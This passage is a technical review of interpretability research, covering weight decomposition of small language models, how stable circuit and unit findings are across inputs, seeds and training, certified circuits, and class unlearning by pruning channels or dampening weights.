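Random combinations can miss such flaws when errors cancel. If a hundred pairs like R and −R all push the output in the same direction, and each piece has a random strength, the total error is typically about 4 times the most that one pair can cause, but the worst combination causes 100 times that amount. VPD therefore also runs an optimizer that searches for harmful masks. During training, the search takes only three steps per batch, but it continues from the masks it found before.

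Two earlier methods, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, lacked this search. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes the problems of the attribution-based original, published earlier that year. Each component was as large as the whole network, so memory ran out quickly. The method estimated from gradients which components mattered, and researchers had to specify in advance how many would matter on each input. It found the right components in small artificial networks, but only with carefully tuned settings. The stochastic version introduced rank-one pieces, learned importances and random masks. A rank-one piece of a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. The new method succeeded on artificial networks where the old one had failed. But when Bushnaq and colleagues later tried it on language models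 without the worst-case term, an optimizer could find masks that made the predictions worse than random.

### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-weight model into 38,912 pieces. Of these, 9,972 had more than negligible average importance. About 205 pieces were important on a typical token.

The table shows how well the pieces predict text without the remainder. Loss is the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

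| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 matters because even small improvements take a great deal of computation late in training. The important pieces reproduce what the model had learned in the first eighth of its training but lack some of what it learned later.

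The clearest gain over labeling units is in attention. An attention layer compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to determine which tokens to take information from. Many language models have a "previous-token head", which attends mostly to the token just before the current one. This model has one in its second layer, but VPD found a query piece and a key piece there that produce the same behavior across several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had strongly attended to them. Someone who labeled and switched off only one head would miss the other heads involved.

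Results from VPD also suggest that sufficiency tests can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her" and found six, which alone raised the probability to 0.895. The six form two sensible-looking paths, one that carries femaleness from "princess" to the next position and one that detects a verb and promotes pronouns. But in a stress test where an optimizer chose the strengths of all the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included this test kept 150 pieces, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. The other 144 pieces presumably include many that suppress competing answers. Many published circuits come from searches without such a test, so they may make the computation look much simpler than it is.

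### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wide replacement for an MLP block that reproduces the block's output with only a few active features. VPD raised the loss less than normally trained transcoders with the same number of active parts. That comparison is unfair because VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, while transcoders are normally trained on each block's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both on the final predictions, VPD's advantage disappeared, and the best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

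But those transcoders worked well only under their training conditions, in which they always received the original model's activations. When each one received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's loss increase stayed about the same. Transcoders seem to learn partly to fit their training conditions, which matters when drawing conclusions about the original weights.

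Transcoders also tend to split one feature into several narrower ones when they are given room for more features. By contrast, VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces whether it had half or four times the usual number available. This count leaves out some rarely used pieces that the figure of 9,972 includes. The researchers also report that only 2.7 percent of the pieces in their smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 percent for transcoder features. This is weaker evidence than the stable count, because pieces from different VPD runs often have no close match.

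### Editing emoticons by hand

If a piece reads one thing and writes another, it should be possible to change what it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. They replaced the write direction of one of these pieces with the direction that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

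They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to a weight matrix. LoRA with 10 training examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The researchers say they chose this example because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, and that this was the first editing technique they tried. The edit shows that a piece can have the effect its description predicts, but fine-tuning is still the better tool if enough examples are available.

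### Looking only for the pieces behind one task

Splitting up a whole model takes a lot of compute and is unnecessary for someone who cares about only one class or fact. But running the method on that class alone doesn't work. In the two-by-two layer, the piece [3, 0; 3, 0] gives the correct output of (3, 3) on cat images, just as A does, so the method can't distinguish the two pieces using cat images alone. Yet subtracting [3, 0; 3, 0] from W changes the output for dogs from (1, −1) to (−2, −4).

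*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026, ICML workshop) solves this by using two sets of text. On the target text, the pieces have to reproduce the model's predictions without relying on the remainder. On general text, the remainder stays fully on, and the method penalizes pieces that matter there too. Computations that the model never uses on the target text therefore end up in the remainder, and the pieces interfere as little as possible with how the model processes other text.

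They applied this to CSS, the language that sets the layout and colors of web pages, using the same four-layer model. The process took about 7 percent of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and the model tended to repeat one token, such as "the" in English.

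These pieces make a reasonable CSS module, but many also matter for other text, so deleting them all would not be a good way to remove the model's ability to predict CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for pieces that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such pieces one at a time made the model's predictions worse on CSS and did not change its predictions on other languages.

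Their most precise edit targeted two very common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model, they found 248 pieces for these lines. Some were specific to one line, and removing those erased the ending "np" or "pd" with almost no effect on other text. When they ran the method without general text, removing any of the pieces they found had heavy side effects.

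They also swapped the write directions within two pairs of pieces, each with one piece for numpy and one for pandas. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and most other predictions barely changed. This is better evidence than the deletion, because the pieces were never trained to be swappable. The researchers tried only these two pairs, so they didn't pick the best of many attempts.

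### Describing single weights

If most of a model's weights are zero, the remaining ones may be simple enough to describe without any decomposition. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on two transformers whose training had forced about 98 to 99 percent of their weights to zero. For each sampled weight, they did the following:

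1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write about 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short program. One rule was "the token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs (the recovery). Then restore it only where the rule does not apply (the inverse).
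4. Score the rule by the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and keep the best one.
5. Test that rule on new text.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule also has to apply to at most half of all tokens, because a rule that always applies would recover the whole loss increase without explaining when the weight matters.

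The paper's abstract says that 12 to 31 percent of weights in the sparse models have such a description, but its detailed results give different figures:

| Model | Pass on one new text | Pass reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| ordinary, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

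These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The last column is the best measure, because a rule can pass once by luck, and luck seems to explain most of the successes in ordinary models. The percentages also vary with the language model that writes the rules, by up to about 30 points on the looser measures, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

Weights can show distinctions that a unit's label misses. One unit in the Python model would get the label "digits" from its activations, but its nine nonzero incoming weights had separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. However, a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules also use only nearby tokens, so they can't express a condition like "inside an unfinished quotation", and a weight with such a role would count as unexplained.

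### Large connections that do nothing useful

The connections between parts can mislead even when the parts are perfectly interpretable. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the source of the "IN" and "utions" example in the first section, distinguishes a connection's size (how strongly one part pushes another), its effectiveness (how much it changes the model's predictions) and its helpfulness (how much removing it raises the loss). A connection that is ineffective or harmful counts as interference.

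A connection's effectiveness is approximately half the variance of its contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, with each token weighted by its probability and the result averaged over text. Suppose a connection adds 2 to the score of one token and nothing to the others. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the variance is 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and the effectiveness is 0.5. If the probability is 0.001, the effectiveness is about 0.002, which is 250 times smaller. The connection to "utions" is large, but the rest of the model makes that token very unlikely, so the connection has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the best ones from "IN".

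Helpful and harmful connections occurred at all sizes, so ranking connections by size would select many harmful ones. Ranking them by effectiveness worked better. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective 85 percent raised the loss by only 0.1. Removing interference makes the description cleaner, but the description is still long. The one-layer model has 2.9 million weights, and writing out every connection between its interpretable parts produces about 331 million connections. The remaining 15 percent is about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of weights in the original model.

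### Whether the pieces are the network's real parts

Goodfire argues that if pieces add up to the original network, are simple, rarely matter and still behave like the model, "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure". The edits support this, and so do tests on artificial networks with known parts. In one such network with 100 mechanisms, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three inputs and recovered exactly the three mechanisms that process them. These results don't rule out other sets of pieces with the same properties.

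The pieces depend on the data. If the two-by-two layer had received only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best pieces would be its two columns, [2, 0; 1, 0] and [0, 1; 0, 2]. The first column is R, the piece that VPD correctly rejected as spurious for cats and dogs. The weights are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the weights alone which pieces are real. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that their targeted pieces also differ from those of a full decomposition, because they cover only the activations that occur on the target text.

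Repeated runs on the same data also give different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from five random starting points and matched each piece to the most similar one in another run, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, against 0.13 for untrained pieces. For whole pieces, which have to match in both their read and write directions, it was 0.28, against 0.01 before training. That is well above chance, but still low enough that a typical piece has no close counterpart in another run. Transcoders with their usual training scored 0.61 to 0.81.

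Targeted runs were more consistent. Two decompositions of the numpy and pandas lines gave very similar read directions and mostly similar write directions. When the researchers decomposed each line separately, 69 of the 77 pieces from the joint run had a strong match in the separate runs. However, two short memorized lines are a much easier case than all the text a model can process.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions. That would be acceptable for editing, where a component only has to do what its description predicts, but it would be a problem for claims that a particular component is *the* place where the model stores a fact.

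It is also unclear how faithful the current pieces are. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 with 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 25 with 160 steps and 40 with 320, compared with about 67 when all the matrices are set to zero. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible mask, because an optimizer can add up tiny amounts of noise from many unused pieces in a way that no real edit would. That is reasonable, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough, and they expect much more is achievable.

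The models are also small. LLaMA-3.1-8B, discussed in the previous section, is about 120 times larger than the one VPD split up. The published dimensions of the helper network that computes the importances imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Researchers can examine each piece individually, but the rule for when it matters is inside the helper network, which nobody has interpreted.

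Redundancy is the most serious problem for deletion. In the saturated network from the previous section, the cat score is the smaller of 1 and h2 + h3. A decomposition could mark the weights behind h2 as important and those behind h3 as unimportant, or the reverse, and pass every test. But if only the weights marked important were deleted, the network would still recognize cats. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that targeted decomposition may make this worse, because backups can end up unnoticed in the remainder. In their numpy experiment, the ending "np" vanished even though the remainder stayed in the model, so it contained no working backup. They expect facts about the world to be harder to remove than a short memorized line of code.

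## Whether repeated measurements pick the same parts

A list of the units linked to a class usually comes from one measurement, and a second measurement may produce a different list. A researcher can repeat the measurement with different inputs, in another run of the method, with different settings, on a copy of the network retrained from a new random start, or on the same network after further training. A list that stays the same in one of these tests can change completely in another.

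### Other inputs

Unit labels often change when researchers resample the images, as described earlier, but attribution rankings can change far more. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 language models, which sometimes repeat one answer without stopping when asked for a long list, such as the 88 constellations. They recorded six such loops in each of two models. For each loop, they used gradient times activation to rank the units in one layer by how strongly those units promoted the repeated text.

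| Model | Rank correlation, same prompt | Top-100 overlap, same prompt | Rank correlation, different prompts | Top-100 overlap, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4B | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 31B | 0.122 | 0.205 | 0.138 | 0.198 |

Two loops from the same prompt gave almost unrelated rankings. Most of the top units on one list were missing from the next. The lists still overlapped more than expected by chance, which would be about one shared unit for two lists of 100 drawn from the 10,240 units in E4B's layer.

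Each of these rankings came from a single text, and using more texts makes the rankings more consistent. *RACE* (2026) selected the most important 1 percent of MLP units in a language model using different numbers of programming problems. The units selected with 10 problems had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 with those selected using all 378. The overlap rose to 0.82 with 100 problems and 0.92 with 300. These figures are inflated because the full set contained every smaller set. Selections based on two separate sets of 300 problems would probably agree less.

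In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate that varies with the sample. They measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the average effect. When they used a fast gradient-based estimate instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

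Averaging reduces this noise. If a connection's score has a standard deviation of half its average across inputs, averaging over 100 inputs reduces the standard error to about 5 percent of the average. But the researcher then keeps only connections that score above some cut-off, and if many scores are close to it, even small errors change which connections are kept.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the inputs and used each to find a circuit. Across three language models and three tasks, the circuits overlapped by 0.561 on average. The overlap was 0.790 with new sets of prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. It's unclear why new prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did.

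Other circuits are much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the connections that distinguish living from lifeless things. Three runs with different examples gave circuits that overlapped by 0.8 to 1. The effect was also unusually concentrated in a few connections, which should therefore stand out in almost any sample. Removing the top 20 connections from GPT-2 left an accuracy of 2 percent, while removing the most damaging of the other sets of 20 left 87 percent.

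Large parts also recur more reliably than single units. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) describes five searches for the parts of two protein models that detect repeated sequences. The searches agreed well on attention heads and MLP blocks. But of the single units that appeared in any of the five circuits, only 36 percent in one model and 18 percent in the other appeared in at least four. Li and Subramani similarly found that circuits for different inputs mostly reused the same heads and blocks but mostly didn't reuse the same single units. This is a problem for precise editing, which depends on identifying small parts reliably.

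### Useful edits from unstable rankings

Lazaridis and colleagues still reduced repetition by editing units from their rankings. They used the rankings only as a source of candidates, tried many edits on complete answers, and kept those that worked best. They then tested the chosen edits with new random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and six prompts they had not used in the selection.

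| Edit | Loops in the answers used to choose it | Loops in new answers |
|---|---|---|
| E2B: reverse the output of one unit | 13 to 0, of 128 | 6 to 4, of 96 |
| E4B: zero the output weights of three units | 14 to 2, of 128 | 18 to 2, of 96 |
| 31B: zero the output weights of 1,062 units | 14 to 1, of 128 | 13 to 3, of 96 |

The single-unit edit seemed to work perfectly at first but failed the new test, where it removed five loops and caused three others. The edits to E4B and 31B did much better there. In E4B, none of five random edits of the same size in the same layer worked as well. The same was true of 31B when it reasoned before answering, the only condition in which it looped in the new test.

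How far these results generalize is uncertain. Four of the six new prompts were rewordings of prompts used to choose the edits. When the researchers took into account that they had only six prompts, the improvement was still clear for four models combined but not for any single model.

Editing only the units that ranked highly every time worked badly in the 31B model. Two prompts asked for the episodes of different television series, and removing only the units that ranked highly for both left 9 to 11 loops in 64 answers, compared with 13 before the edit. Removing 1,000 units chosen for one prompt and 100 chosen for the other left none. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shared sets contained at most 33 units, but it fits the researchers' view that different prompts lead to different loops, sustained by different units.

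An edit can also be more stable than the list of parts used to make it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that finds a circuit of sparse-autoencoder features and averages their directions into a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to change its behavior. When the method was rerun with new examples, the circuits' connections overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77, but the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 and nearly the same effect on behavior. Averaging over many features makes the exact selection matter less.

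### Other runs and settings

Changing a method's settings can replace nearly the whole circuit, even when the network and inputs stay the same. Méloux and colleagues tested seven configurations of closely related methods on a small Llama model. One task was to complete a range of years with a later year. On this task, changing how they combined scores across inputs and what they substituted for the original activations turned a circuit of 28 connections into one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Each gave the same answer as the full model on about 80 percent of inputs, so agreement with the model is no reason to prefer either one.

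On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.071, or one shared connection. That result is less informative because both circuits' outputs differed from the model's on more than two thirds of inputs. If neither circuit reproduces the model's behavior, the low overlap may only show that the search failed.

Some methods also involve random choices. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds. When the autoencoder had 512 features, 91.8 percent of them had a match in the second run, but with 32,768 features only 54.5 percent did.

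Researchers also need to repeat the random draws they use for comparison. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing one random set of attention heads from a language model gave 36 percent on the study's measure, while the average for eight other random sets was 8 percent. Someone who had drawn only the first set could have badly misjudged how much the selected heads differed from random ones.

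### Certified Circuits

Voting over many runs can make a list more stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add a vote to existing methods of finding circuits. For an image class, it works as follows:

1. Take 50 images of the class and delete each one with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Score the network's channels on the remaining images and keep the highest-scoring share in each layer.
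3. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions, and count how often each channel is kept.
4. Include a channel if a statistical test shows that more than 95 percent of such runs would keep it. Exclude it if more than 95 percent would drop it. Otherwise, abstain.

If three channels are kept in 990, 600 and 5 of the 1,000 runs, a majority vote would include the first two. The stricter rule includes the first, excludes the third and leaves the second undecided, which also keeps it out of the circuit. In pictures of what activates the channels, those included for "digital watch" responded to watch faces, while many undecided channels responded to hands and wrists.

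The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. If someone adds, removes or replaces one image, this affects a run only if the run uses that image, which has a probability of 0.4. The share of runs that keep a channel can therefore change by at most 0.4. For r changes, the limit is 1 − 0.6^r. A channel kept in more than 95 percent of runs must still have a majority afterward as long as 0.95 − (1 − 0.6^r) is at least 0.5. In general, with a deletion probability p and a threshold τ, this gives

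r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the settings above, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one image in 50. With larger sets of examples, researchers can delete more of them in each run. In one language task, a deletion probability of 0.99 gave a guarantee against 59 changes.

Anani and colleagues state that the whole circuit provably stays the same, but their proof shows only that an included channel is still kept in a majority of runs. Its share can fall below the 95 percent needed for inclusion. Suppose 40 percent of runs use a certain image, and a channel is kept in all of those runs and in 91.8 percent of the others. Its overall share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.918, or about 95.1 percent, so it is included. If someone deletes the image, the share falls to 91.8 percent and the rule abstains.

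The researchers also repeated the whole procedure with 40 seeds on 100 ImageNet classes, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. The seeds changed only which of the original 50 images per class each run deleted, while the trained network stayed the same. Averaging over 1,000 deletions removes most of this random variation. The basic scoring method makes no random choices, so repeating it on the same images would give an overlap of exactly 1. The high overlap therefore shows that 1,000 runs are enough for the vote to produce nearly the same circuit each time. It doesn't show that a retrained network would have the same circuit, or that the basic method was unstable when repeated on the same images.

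On ImageNet, the certified circuits recognized 95 percent of images of their class using 34 percent of the channels, while the basic method's circuits recognized 83 percent using 70 percent of the channels. But the test used only images of the target class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" for every picture would score perfectly, much as h4 does for dogs. On photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the full network was right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits 94 percent. A large part of that improvement may come from a bias toward the circuit's own class.

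### Retraining from another seed

Measurements within one network can be compared unit by unit, but separately trained networks have no common order for their units. In the four-unit network, swapping h2 and h4, together with all their weights, would leave every score the same. This is called permutation symmetry. Four units have 24 possible orders, all equivalent, and training from a new seed may produce any of them. Asking whether unit 150 detects airplanes in both networks would therefore be meaningless, so researchers have to match units by what they do.

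Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, matched units by correlating their activations over 100 million tokens of text. They used five copies of GPT-2, trained on the same data from different seeds. For each unit in one copy, they computed

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best correlation with a unit − best correlation with a random mixture of units).

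The second term allows for matches that would arise by chance in a large layer. If a unit's best match is 0.8 and the best random mixture reaches 0.2, its excess is 0.6. A unit counted as universal if its excess was above 0.5. In the small GPT-2, 4.16 percent of units were universal, compared with about 1.3 percent in the medium one. These units were usually easy to interpret. One, for example, responds when the previous token contains a comma.

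The difference between the two sizes may be partly an artifact. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the best random mixture may match better in larger models, which would lower the excess even if the real matches were equally good. The copies may also have learned the same things despite the low percentages, with one copy storing in mixtures of units what another stores in single units. Matching single units corrects for differences in their order but not for this mixing.

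The few units that recur seem important. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) switched off these universal units in five copies of the small GPT-2, which greatly changed the models' predictions. Switching off all the other units reportedly changed the predictions very little. That would mean around 94 percent of the MLP units hardly matter, even together, a result surprising enough to need replicating.

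Retrained networks tend to look more alike on a larger scale. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the overall internal organization of a small language model was very similar across four seeds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which small networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group always used the same general algorithm, but represented it differently depending on the seed.

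Networks trained on the same task from different seeds can differ almost completely in their details. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compared numerical fingerprints of small networks trained from 32 seeds on each of two tasks. The average similarity was 0.18 to 0.20, close to that of unrelated fingerprints, and no two networks shared a circuit. A list of weights from one network therefore can't be used directly to edit a retrained copy, but a description of what those weights do may help someone find their counterparts.

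### Further training

Each unit keeps its position in the network as training continues, so researchers can compare the lists directly. Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of the universal units at one checkpoint in GPT-2's original training were still universal at the next, 100,000 steps later. In the last two layers, the share was above 90 percent.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked which units matter for a grammatical task during training. The sets of important units generally shrank, and most units in the smaller of two consecutive sets were also in the larger. The study divides the overlap by the size of the smaller set, so shrinking doesn't count as change. If a set of 100 units shrinks to 10 of those units, this measure is 1, but the Jaccard overlap is 0.1.

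A network can also keep changing after its accuracy has stopped improving. In the small networks trained from 32 seeds, test accuracy rose suddenly, but 90 percent of the reorganization that followed typically took another 1,250 to 1,850 steps. A list of parts made when accuracy levels off may be out of date by the end of training.

Fine-tuning can change most of the units ranked as most important for a task. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared the 200 most important units for several tasks before and after instruction tuning and found that only 8 to 29 percent were the same, although the top units remained concentrated in the same layers. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that the parts of arithmetic circuits changed during fine-tuning. New circuits found at each stage still reproduced the model's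 behavior well, with scores above 80 percent on most tasks.

The type of training also affects how much of the original circuit survives. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers. When each had reached its best performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit. After either type of training, it's safer to repeat the measurement on the fine-tuned model than to reuse the list from the original model.

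### Why two correct methods can disagree

Some disagreement would remain even with unlimited data and no random choices. In the four-unit network, h2 and h3 can each identify cats alone. Suppose a method goes through the units in order and removes each one that the network can do without. It removes h1 and h2, then keeps h3 for cats and h4 for dogs. If it goes through the units in reverse order, it keeps h4, removes h3, keeps h2 and removes h1. The two results, {h3, h4} and {h2, h4}, have an overlap of 1/3, although both reduced networks classify every image correctly.

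Methods based on patching give other results because h2 and h3 form an OR gate. Patching one unit at a time finds both units when the pasted activations come from a cat, and neither when they come from a dog. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behavior needs only one connection from each OR gate, which can be any of them. A complete account of the gate has to include all its connections.

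In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched very small networks exhaustively to see how many alternative circuits a trained network can contain. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR (1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), they found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to describe a circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR.

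They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for units whose activations followed each algorithm's steps, even after interventions. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

Many of the 85 circuits probably differ by only a connection or two, since the count treats every variant as a separate circuit. But the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. Part of a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Considering only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation.

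Training one network to compute several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Large models have many more units than these networks but also perform many more tasks, so it isn't clear whether they have more explanations or fewer.

The researchers call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. They note that some people may not need a unique explanation, because one can be useful for predicting or controlling a network even if others fit equally well. One explanation is enough to build a module that recognizes cats, but not to remove a network's ability to recognize them.

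### What agreement proves

In their study of variance, Méloux and colleagues point out that noise from a small sample can also make circuits unstable, so instability doesn't prove that several explanations are correct. More data would reduce the noise but would never settle the choice between h2 and h3. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their own average was only 0.561.

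A list that passes such a test doesn't depend much on which inputs happened to be in the sample, but the listed parts may still not matter. The audit by Eswar and colleagues found rankings that were stable but wrong. Agreement with a method's own scores isn't an independent check either. In *Induction Meets Biology*, the units that recurred across searches were mostly those with the highest attribution scores, but the searches had used those scores to select them. To test whether the parts matter, researchers have to remove them and compare the damage with that from removing several random sets.

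A list can be stable and causally correct but incomplete. The method that removes units in order, starting with h1, will keep h3 for cats on any sample of images, and h3 is necessary in the network that remains, but repeating the measurement will never add h2 to the list.

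## Removing a class or a fact through its weights

An incomplete list of the weights that encode a class or a fact is a particular problem for someone who wants to delete it. Researchers call the removal of learned data or abilities from a trained model machine unlearning. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy laws that give people a right to have their data erased. The safest method is to retrain the network from scratch on only the data to be kept (the retain set), but this can take as much computation as the original training. Researchers therefore try to change only the weights that encode the data to be removed (the forget set), and compare the result with a retrained network.

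Deleting the "cat" unit from a network's last layer is an easy way to stop it from ever predicting that class. Accuracy on the other classes can only rise, because some images the network used to misclassify as cats will now get the right label. But the earlier layers still contain all the information that distinguished cats. Changing deeper weights is worthwhile only if it removes more than deleting the unit does.

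### Pruning the channels of a class

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, worked on networks that many devices train together without sharing their images, which makes retraining slow. They chose channels with TF-IDF, a formula from search engines that finds words common in one document and rare in others. Here the channels are the words and the classes are the documents:

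score = (the channel's share of the layer's activation on the class) × log((1 + C)/(1 + c)),

where C is the number of classes and c is the number of classes on which the channel is at least as active as the average channel in its layer. With ten classes, the logarithm is about 1.7 for a channel that is active on one class, and 0 for a channel that is active on all ten.

They zeroed the highest-scoring 5 to 15 percent of channels, depending on the network, then fine-tuned the pruned network on the other classes. In the networks in the table below, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from between 44 and 92 percent to 0 percent after pruning, and was still 0 percent after fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on the other classes.

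| Network and images | Before | After pruning | After fine-tuning | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 20.8% | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 11.1% | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 50.0% | 5.4% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 50.3% | 1.5% | 59.7% | 59.6% |

The final result matches retraining and took roughly an eighth to an eleventh of the training. But the column after pruning shows that the pruned channels were not specific to the class. A network that gives the same one of the nine remaining CIFAR-10 classes as its answer for every image scores 11.1 percent on those nine classes and 0 percent on the forgotten class.

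Wang and colleagues take the quick recovery of the other classes as evidence that they pruned the right channels, but fine-tuning on images without the removed class could explain the final result just as well. In another study, described next, five epochs of fine-tuning on the other classes reduced an unpruned network's accuracy on the missing class from 80.9 percent to 0, although accuracy on the other classes also fell by 12 points. Pruning random channels before fine-tuning would have shown whether the choice of channels mattered, but Wang and colleagues compared their method only with retraining and a method based on Fisher information.

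The score also misses units that a class needs but shares with other classes. In the four-unit network, h4 is the only unit active on dogs, so the other three score zero for dogs. h4 scores zero too, because it is just as active on cats and its logarithm is therefore zero, even though the network can't recognize dogs without it. A successor, *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025), still picks filters by how much more strongly the target class activates them than other classes do, so it also relies on a link between selectivity and importance that ablation studies found to be weak.

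### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, weakened single weights instead of removing channels, and did no fine-tuning afterward. They start from a rule that would fail: use Fisher information to find every weight that matters to the forget set, and set it to zero. Most weights matter at least slightly to every class, so this would destroy the network. Dampening therefore compares two importances for each weight, F_f on the forget set and F_D on the whole training set:

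- If F_f is at most α times F_D, leave the weight alone.
- Otherwise, multiply the weight by β = min(λ · F_D/F_f, 1).

The threshold α determines which weights change, and λ determines how much they shrink. Suppose a weight of 0.8 has a forget importance of 40 and an overall importance of 2, with α = 10 and λ = 1. Since 40 is more than 10 × 2 = 20, the rule multiplies the weight by β = 1 × 2/40 = 0.05, which reduces it to 0.04. If its forget importance were 15, the weight would stay at 0.8. With these settings, every selected weight shrinks by more than 90 percent.

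Because F_D is calculated over the whole training set, someone can compute it once and then discard the data. This also limits the choice of α, because the forget set is part of the training set. If the forgotten class makes up a tenth of the images, F_D is at least a tenth of F_f, so no weight's ratio F_f/F_D can exceed a threshold of 10, however specialized the weight is. With 100 equally common classes, the largest possible ratio is 100.

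| Class forgotten and network | Forgotten class, before and after | Other classes, before and after | Other classes, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| rocket (of 100 classes), ResNet18 | 80.9%, 0% | 76.3%, 74.5% | 72.8% |
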